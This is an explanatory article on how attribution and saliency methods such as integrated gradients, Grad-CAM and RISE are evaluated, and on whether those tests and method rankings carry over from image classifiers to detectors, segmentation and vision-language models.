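# Testing attribution methods beyond image classification: detection, segmentation and vision-language models

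## Attribution maps and how they are usually tested

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its influence on a chosen output of a machine-learning model. For an image, the scores form a grid, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the picture. This heatmap is called an attribution map. Engineers use attribution maps to trace a model's mistakes and find shortcuts it has learned. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation.

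Most of the evidence about which attribution methods work comes from image classifiers, models that assign a label to a whole picture. Many vision systems instead draw boxes around objects, label every pixel or answer questions in words. A method that works well on classifiers may not explain these systems equally well.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, illustrate the idea with a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. ResNet50, a standard classifier, detects both sheep and a cow. The red areas cover the white animals in the map for "sheep" and the black one in the map for "cow". The classifier apparently mistook the black sheep for a cow, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that its training data contained few black sheep.

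One photograph gave two maps because each map explains a different target score, which is a single number computed from the model's output. With a classifier, the target score is easy to choose because the model already outputs the probability of the class in question.

### How the methods compute a map

The simplest methods use the gradient, which measures how much the target score $y$ would change if one pixel $x_i$ changed slightly:

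$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the value for every pixel. In *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, Abhishek and Kamath (2022) point out that taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel raises or lowers the score.

Gradients have a worse problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

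$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

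Grad-CAM works on a coarser level. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter $k$ in the last such layer produces a small grid $A^k$ recording where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each grid a weight $w_k$, the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells $u$, and then add the weighted grids and discard negative values:

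$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_u}$$

For the VGG network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to cover the image. The score $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, such as a class score or the probability of a caption.

RISE needs no access to the network's internals. It draws a random 7 by 7 pattern of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, darkens the image wherever the mask is low, and records the target score. After thousands of repetitions (4,000 for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet50) it averages the masks, each weighted by the score it produced:

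$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I \odot M_i$ is the image under mask $i$, and $M_i(\lambda)$ is the mask's value at pixel $\lambda$. A pixel is rated important if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Computing one map requires running the model thousands of times.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current vision models, cut the image into patches and mix information between patches through attention weights. Reading those weights directly is tempting, but after a few layers every position already holds a blend of the others. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for text, follows the mixing back to the input. It averages the attention matrix of each layer over its parallel "heads", adds the identity matrix $I$ to account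 for the connections that carry each position forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

On a small model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, while rollout reached 0.71. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes another limit of rollout in image transformers: it estimates what flows into the classifier's summary position regardless of the class, so for the sheep photograph it would return the same map for "sheep" and "cow".

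A newer, less common approach is to train a second network to produce the map in a single pass, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) did in *Learn to Rank*.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model relied on, while plausibility is how well it matches what a person would point to. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass under them, a map that highlights the grass is faithful but would look wrong to almost anyone. Faithfulness and plausibility coincide only when the model relies on the same things people do, and a major reason to compute a map is to find out whether it does.

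Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on further images from the same search engine but scored only 82% on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. When they added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 90%. A map centred on a stethoscope would have been more plausible but would have hidden the fault. The improvement after retraining is indirect but decent evidence that the maps were faithful.

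Measurements also show that a method with better localisation can be less faithful. *Playing the Network Backward*, a method paper from 2026, introduces a family of methods and compares it with existing ones on a vision transformer. On average, the version tuned for localisation put 0.711 of its attribution inside the outline of the labelled object, against 0.644 for the best existing methods. The paper also reports pixel flipping, which tests faithfulness by removing highly ranked pixels and measuring how much of the model's score remains, so lower is better. The same version did worse on this test than an older method, AttnLRP, scoring 7.48 against 6.43.

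### The standard tests

Nobody has a list of the pixels a network used, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked regions first and record how fast the target score falls. If the map is right, the score should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve.

Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 on the full image, 0.3 once the highest-ranked third of the pixels is removed, 0.1 once two thirds are removed, and 0 once all are removed. If the points are joined with straight lines, the first and last scores count half, so the area under the curve is (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.283. A worse map might yield 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.617. The formula in Schinagl and colleagues instead averages the scores after each removal, which would give 0.133 for the first curve. The two methods nearly agree when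 there are hundreds of small steps, but figures from different papers are not comparable when there are only a few large ones.

An insertion test reverses the process, starting from an emptied image and restoring the highest-ranked regions first. A faster rise in the model's score gives a larger area under the curve, which is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who brought both tests into wide use, report deletion areas on ResNet50 of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion areas of 0.727 for RISE and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

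Both tests need a value to replace the removed pixels, such as black, the mean colour or a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. Since the choice can change the result, Schinagl and colleagues average over three replacement values. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year before *RISE*. An image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that separated the artefacts of altering an image from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead, though most of the field kept using deletion and insertion.

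The pointing game measures plausibility. It counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the annotated object, and the score is the share of hits. The test takes little compute but is crude. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP scored highest, at 96%. KernelSHAP gives whole blocks of pixels the same value, and the test counted a hit if any pixel of the top block lay inside the object. When the researchers instead drew a single pixel at random from that block, KernelSHAP no longer scored highest.

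A randomisation check tests only whether the map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea with a linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights must change the explanation. In a deep network, they replace the learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from layer to layer or one layer at a time, and compare the maps before and after. A second version compares maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the usual measures for comparing the maps, including rank correlation and structural similarity between images. A map that barely changes is no use for debugging, and some popular methods fail the check in this way. Passing does little to show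 that the map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions to detectors.

### What recent papers test on

Researchers usually test attribution maps on ImageNet or a subset of it. The standard version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Each image has one label and often shows one large object near the centre. CIFAR images also have one label each, but they are only 32 by 32 pixels. Pascal VOC has 20 classes and includes scenes with several objects. It also provides bounding boxes and object outlines to check the maps against.

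Pointing-game accuracy depends heavily on the images used and is lower for busier scenes. In the results that Petsiuk and colleagues collected, every method's accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points from Pascal VOC to COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with more and smaller objects. RISE on VGG16, for example, fell from 87% to 51%. The drop doesn't show that the maps became less faithful, because smaller objects are easier to miss by chance.

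Other tasks differ from image classification in their outputs as well as their images. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence score, usually after a step that removes duplicates. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which means 50,176 decisions for a 224 by 224 image. A vision-language model takes images and text and returns either a score for how well they match or new text, generated piece by piece with a probability for each piece. To compare boxes or regions, researchers use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. For example, two 10 by 10 squares, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 square units and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33.

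Three method papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, though they are not a survey. Two consider only classifiers, while the third, *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), goes well beyond them.

| Work | Images | Models | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schinagl and colleagues | ImageNet, 50,000 validation images | Two vision transformers | Class probability |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes; 2,743 image-and-class pairs from Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ResNet-50, one vision transformer | Class score |
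| Gu and colleagues | ImageNet; COCO and LVIS (detection); RefCOCO (finding an object from a phrase); COCO captions | ResNet-101 and two CLIP image-text models; Grounding DINO and Florence-2; two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL | Class probability; confidence in an object; mean probability of selected caption words |

*Playing the Network Backward* leaves transfer to other kinds of data to future work. None of the three explains the output of a segmentation model. The pixel outlines in Pascal VOC are used here only as ground truth for evaluating a classifier's attribution maps.

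Two of the three also build the test into the method. Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer to do well on deletion and insertion, and Gu and colleagues search for the order of regions that does well on both. Good scores on those tests are therefore partly a result of the design. Schinagl and colleagues concede that the two measures are only proxies, and they also report others. *PhaseWin* is mainly about speed. On one CLIP classifier, it reached an insertion area of 0.799, against 0.824 for an exhaustive step-by-step search, with about half as many runs of the model.

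Researchers applied attribution methods beyond classification before they tested them there. Selvaraju and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for captions in 2016 but supported them with example pictures, and the captioning demonstration in *RISE* consists of one photograph and three words. Gu and colleagues use the same insertion and deletion procedure for captions, detections and classes, and change only the target score, which for a caption depends on the words they select.

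## What a classification test assumes about the model's output

When a model outputs a list of boxes or a sentence, someone must choose a function $g$ that turns the output $f(x)$ into a target score, $g(f(x))$. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a procedure that takes this combined function and an input and returns a score for each part of the input. The model affects these attribution scores only through $g$, so they cannot explain anything in the output that $g$ leaves out.

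A deletion test then uses a target score again to grade the map, so a different $g$ can change both the map and its grade.

For a detector, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, fix the detection they want to explain, $d_t$, and look for the best match among all the boxes $d_j$ that the detector proposes for the altered image:

$$g_{\text{det}} = \max_{d_j \in f(x)} s(d_t, d_j)$$

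Their method, D-RISE, adapts the random masks of RISE to detectors, and its similarity score $s$ combines the position of the box with its class. For a segmentation model, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, average the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ over the pixels $u$ of a chosen region $M$:

$$g_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M} p_c(x)_u$$

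For a text generator, a natural choice is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its words $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (strictly, over tokens, which are words or pieces of words):

$$g_{\text{text}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each form has variants. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them, and compares the new text with the original when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Some tasks need several targets for one input. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, classifying a document has one target, labelling its words has one target per word, and answering a question has two, for the answer's start and end positions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) computes a map for every element of a forecast and adds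 up the absolute values, so the result doesn't show whether an input pushed the forecast up or down.

### An example with three regions

Suppose a detector finds a dog on a pavement, and only three regions of the image matter: the dog's head $H$, its body $B$ and the pavement $P$. Each variable is 1 while its region is visible and 0 once it is removed. The class score is $0.6H + 0.3B + 0.1P$, because the head is the most useful region for identifying a dog. The overlap between the new box and the original one is $0.2H + 0.5B + 0.3P$, because the position of the edges depends mostly on the body and its contrast with the pavement. Map 1 ranks the regions head, body, pavement, and Map 2 ranks them body, pavement, head. The areas reported below are calculated by joining the points with straight lines, as in the goldfish example.

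| Map | Class score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area | Box overlap after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.333 | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.533 |
| Map 2 | 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.600 | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.400 |

A smaller area is better, so map 1 is better on the class score and map 2 is better on box overlap. Both tests use the same detector, image and removal procedure.

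If class score and overlap are combined in a weighted average, the ranking of the two maps depends on the weights chosen. Map 1 ranks higher if the class score gets more than a third of the weight, and map 2 ranks higher if it gets less.

### What a single number can miss

Classification also involves a choice of $g$, although papers often don't state it. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds to every logit an amount that depends on one corner of the network's last feature grid. The altered classifier makes the same predictions, and Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities stay the same, but maps computed from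 the logits are badly distorted.

A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) helps explain the difference. If $E_k$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$, before negative values are discarded, then the map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (E_c - E_k)$$

The probability map therefore shows what favours class $c$ over its rivals. If a patch of fur raises the scores for "dog" and "cat" equally, it favours neither over the other. The choice between probabilities and logits also affects which methods look good. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, while integrated-gradients methods did better with logits.

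Text generators show the same sensitivity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions, using the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated token. The correlations between the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62. The rankings for the log-probability and the probability can differ even though the two quantities always rise and fall together. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the factor $p$ rescales every gradient equally at a single input and leaves the order unchanged. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path on which $p$ varies, so the order can change.

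*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) is the most direct theoretical work on the choice of target. It studies networks that predict directions and rotations, such as where a person is looking. The networks output a vector, and a fixed final step keeps its direction and discards its length. An attribution method applied to the raw vector can therefore credit pixels that affect only the length. To measure this error, Bin Zaqy and Bent made images in which one half set the direction and the other half set only the length. In the three-dimensional version, a form of Grad-CAM based on the raw outputs put 72% of its attribution on the half that could not change the prediction.

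That figure is an extreme case because each half of the image had its own branch of the network. When one network processed both halves, the choice between the raw outputs and the decoded direction made almost no difference to Grad-CAM.

Their other main result is that every fixed smooth target score on a sphere of possible outputs has at least two blind points, where a small change in direction has no first-order effect on the score. For example, a network might predict an angle $\theta$ by outputting $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, with their sum as the target score. The sum peaks at 45 degrees, where its slope is zero, so a pixel that turns the prediction slightly gets no credit.

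Bin Zaqy and Bent tested the practical effect on photographs of objects whose orientation a network had to predict. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted orientation moved, with a larger movement indicating a better map. Maps that used every direction in which the output could change moved it by 63.0 degrees on average. Maps based on the sum of the raw outputs moved it by 48.9 degrees. Maps based on a single number that ignored the discarded information moved it by 49.2 degrees, so removing the irrelevant part of the output was not enough to match the first method. The gain held over five training runs of one network, but results on other architectures were less clear.

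The theorem is about spheres, but boxes raise a similar problem. If the target is the sum of a box's left and right coordinates, it doesn't change when the box grows by the same amount on both sides. If the target is the overlap with the original box, it has no well-defined gradient on the unaltered image, because the overlap there is at a sharp peak of 1 and any movement of the box lowers it.

### Other assumptions behind the tests

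The pointing game, like any test that measures how much of a map lies inside a box, assumes that the object is the evidence. This assumption already fails for some classifiers. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted a leaf as well as the cabbage butterfly. A detector's box marks where the object is, but the network may have used something else to find it. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found with D-RISE that ski poles helped a detector find skis and a tap helped it find a sink, although both lay outside the box. The pointing game would count a map that correctly peaked on the tap as a miss. The ski and sink examples depend on D-RISE's maps being right, but the idea that context helps detectors is much older than D-RISE.

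A deletion test also requires the output to still exist after part of the image is removed. A classifier returns a probability for every class, whatever the image, but a detector may propose different boxes after the removal. D-RISE therefore searches for the best match to the original detection, though that match can belong to another object. If two dogs stand close together and the target dog is removed, the other dog's box may still overlap the original one, so the score doesn't fall to zero.

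A text generator may write a different answer after the image changes. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and measure its probability again, since, as Nguyen argues, a new answer would call for a different explanation. The segmentation score can always be computed because the region stays fixed. But Sakib and colleagues take that region from the human annotation, so the score averages over the whole cow even if the model outlined only half of it.

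Averaging results over a dataset assumes that a given drop means the same thing in every case. Suppose one region's mean probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.3 to 0.1. The first drop is larger in absolute terms (0.3 against 0.2), but the second is larger as a share of the starting score (67% against 33%). Sakib and colleagues divide by the starting score, so the second drop counts for more, and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45.

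For text, the sum of log-probabilities usually becomes more negative as the answer gets longer, so long answers can dominate an average. Subtracting angles or times can give the wrong change even within a single case. Bin Zaqy and Bent point out that a prediction moving from 23:50 to 00:10 has moved by 20 minutes, but subtraction gives more than 23 hours. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires every method in a comparison to explain the same number. Where two models produce scores on different scales, it compares only the rankings within each model.

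Finally, an image map can show only evidence in the image. This matters little for a classifier, because the image is its whole input. A vision-language model also receives a question, and each new word depends on the words it has already written. In a text-only model, Nguyen found that when every input token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier words got 29% of it and the question got 25%. Most of the remainder went to markers that structure the conversation. The shares could be very different for a vision-language model. But software usually rescales a heatmap to its own maximum, so an image map would look equally bright whether the image supplied most of the evidence or very little.

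The absence of an object can also be evidence. A model might label a street "empty" because it contains no cars, but a method that scores only what is present can't point to a missing car. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes this as a basic limitation of attribution.

### When one score builds and grades the map

Occlusion is an attribution method that removes one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the target score. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion on two published tests for text classifiers. One test checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the decision. The other correlates the ranking with the drop in score from removing each word alone. The proof is short because occlusion ranks words by the same quantity that the tests measure.

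The same approach works on deletion and insertion tests, although finding the best order takes a search. Zhou and Shah built rankings word by word for a sentiment classifier, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Removing words in the resulting order lowered the classifier's score by 0.740 on average. The order from LIME, the best existing method, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, lowered it by 0.682. Conversely, anyone can design a test on which their own method scores best by grading every map on its distance from the map that method produces.

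Zhou and Shah still recommend the search, and ask why anyone who accepts a test as the measure of quality would use a method that does worse on it. Their maps also did reasonably well on tests they had not been built for. On one such test, removing 25.2% of the words on average was enough to change the classifier's decision, against 28.1% for LIME. Such a map may be good, but winning the test it was built for is weak evidence of that, because the win was almost guaranteed.

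The circularity does more harm when the choice of $g$ is in doubt. In the three-region example, suppose an engineer wants to know why the box ends where it does, but builds the map from the class score and tests it on the same score. The result is map 1, whose area of 0.333 is the lowest that any order can achieve. The engineer can't tell from this result that the map explains the class score rather than where the box ends.

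Work outside classification already tests methods with the same score they use to produce their attributions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the image regions that, shown alone, give the highest probability for a class or for the first token of an answer. It then reports insertion areas, which average that probability as more regions are shown. One of the methods that Sakib and colleagues compare masks each cell of a grid and records the drop in the region score. It ranks first on a deletion test that uses the same score, but a gradient method ranks first on their insertion test, so the advantage does not extend even to a closely related test.

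One safeguard is to grade an attribution map on a different score from the one used to produce it, as Lin and colleagues did. They worked with networks that turn an image into a long list of numbers with no individual meaning. They built their maps from a target score, which was the image's similarity to a set of reference images minus its similarity to a contrasting set. Graded on this same score, their maps came first for every attribution method, model and dataset they tried. They then graded the maps on the class probability from a separate classifier, which is a more informative test because the maps were not built from that probability. With integrated gradients, their target still led the insertion test on ImageNet, at 0.422 against 0.377 for the nearest alternatives. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.386 against 0.403 for one of the alternatives, with overlapping confidence intervals.

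A test that uses a separate number can still have weaknesses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to raise a text model's scores on tests of this kind by manipulating its confidence, without changing its original predictions or explanations. A better score may therefore reflect how the model handles damaged inputs rather than a better map.

### What the axioms guarantee

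Supporters of axiomatic methods have a good reply to much of this. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness for integrated gradients using little more than the fundamental theorem of calculus. The function must be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but it doesn't have to be a class probability. It could also be the average over a region or the log-probability of a fixed answer, provided the network meets these conditions. Lin and colleagues find that the axioms also hold for their similarity scores.

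Linearity, another of the axioms, requires the map for a weighted sum of functions to be the sum of their maps with the same weights. The map for a whole answer is then the sum of the maps for its words, and the map for a region is the average of the maps for its pixels.

In the three-region example, integrated gradients with an empty image as the baseline gives the head, body and pavement 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the class score, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for box overlap. Both sets add up to 1, and each ranks the regions in the best possible order for its own score. The method transfers perfectly even though the ranking of the two maps reverses.

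The condition on the function rules out some targets. Many detectors discard a box when its confidence falls below a threshold, so the final output can jump, and gradients on either side of the jump do not account for it. Nguyen measured a similar failure in a language model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks also changes abruptly. With 200 steps along the path, the typical gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the score was 47% of that change. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

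Although the method broke an axiom on this model, its rankings were still useful for finding the important inputs. On the deletion test, they beat random orders for 91% of the tokens explained, and the size of the gap correlated only weakly with the result (-0.26).

An attribution can satisfy the axioms and still mislead. For example, a function of one variable might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then fall back to 0 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires an attribution of zero, even though the output is falling steeply at the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some moderately flexible model has both. Without further assumptions about the model,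 the attributions alone can't guarantee better than random guessing about whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

When Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. Those experiments changed single pixels slightly, whereas a deletion test removes whole regions, so the result doesn't show that region maps are worthless. The researchers recommend stating the practical question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

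*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring image patches often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models may rely on different features in that case.

The axioms also don't determine which method will do best on a new target, or how much the choice of target will affect each method. Bin Zaqy and Bent trained four networks to tell the time of day from photographs of plants, then compared maps built from the raw outputs with maps built from the predicted time. The switch changed the average movement of the prediction under deletion by at most 0.04 hours for integrated gradients and by up to 1.29 hours for Grad-CAM. It improved Grad-CAM's result on two networks and worsened it on the other two.

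## Whether method rankings hold when data, model or test procedure change

A developer who reads that one attribution method beats another usually wants to use it on a different network and different images. Researchers can most easily test whether the ranking still holds in classification, where they can change the data, model or test procedure and keep the class score as the target. If the ranking changes there, it can't be presumed to hold for a detector or a captioning model, whose outputs differ too.

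### Changing the network

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight classifiers, using the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other seven were transformers or hybrids. In ViT-B/16, a plain vision transformer, every image patch exchanges information with every other. Swin-B restricts this exchange to local windows, and EfficientViT uses a linear form of attention that needs less computation. Two methods ran only on ViT-B/16, so 11 could be compared across all eight networks.

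The table shows four of the methods on four of the networks. The first number in each cell is the share of hits in the pointing game, scored against the object's bounding box. The second is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the object's outline. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the gradient's variance over them. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

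| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |

In the pointing game, Grad-CAM tied for first among the eleven methods on ResNet-50 but came last on EfficientViT-B2, where it did worse than a random point, which hits 61% of the time. Grad-CAM++ fell below this random baseline on ViT-B/16 but scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B.

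Nishankar and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the method rankings for every pair of networks. It averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network and shuffled rankings give about 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Some of the order held across networks. For example, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in the pointing game on all eight.

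High scores in this pointing game are weak evidence of accurate attribution, because the average bounding box covered 59% of the image, usually around the centre. Almost any compact central blob therefore scores close to 1. Eight of the eleven methods reached at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so the test does little to distinguish them.

The outline measure doesn't saturate this way. Objects filled 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores about 0.18. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B drops to 0.51, so about half of its attribution lay outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed this measure for six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods, and none exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM collapses on EfficientViT-B2 under both measures, so the large boxes can't explain it.

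A likely cause is that EfficientViT's last feature grid varies less across locations than Swin's (a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56 on 20 images). Grad-CAM's weighted sum may then peak away from the object. But Nishankar and colleagues used one standard layer per network and didn't search for better ones, so Grad-CAM might do better with a different layer.

The explanation for Grad-CAM++ is more detailed. Grad-CAM averages the first derivatives of the class score $y^c$ over the feature grid, so fluctuations in opposite directions cancel. Grad-CAM++ instead gives location $(i,j)$ of grid $A^k$ a weight built from higher derivatives:

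$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

The weights in Grad-CAM++ become very large when the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more easily when every location affects the class score through the same global attention step. To check, they slightly altered 100 images and measured how much each map changed. On Swin-B, the median change was 0.18 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, whose map for one image changed by 523.

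On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's average change was 1.94 in the main benchmark but 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation. A method's rank can therefore depend on the implementation used.

The reversals concern plausibility, that is, which image regions the maps highlight. The benchmark provides much less evidence about faithfulness. Its main faithfulness test alters groups of pixels and checks whether the class score falls most for the groups with the highest attribution. The average correlations all lay between -0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each alteration changed only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, so the class score may have barely changed. A second faithfulness test came closer to separating the methods but missed significance after correction for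 multiple tests (p = 0.055).

The networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences that seem to come from architecture may be due to size.

### Changing the images

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The datasets ranged from MNIST, with its 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to ImageNet.

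The clearest reversal was between two closely related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepSHAP averages the result over several reference images, which takes more computation but has a stronger theoretical basis. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure.

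However, Gevaert and colleagues changed the network along with the images, using a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 for ImageNet. For Caltech-256 and Places-365, they used the same image size and architecture as for ImageNet, and the methods showed much the same strengths and weaknesses on all three datasets.

Method rankings didn't always hold across datasets, even when image size and architecture were the same. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did better than DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP by some measures and worse by others. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size, tested with the same architecture, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP beat a random map by every measure.

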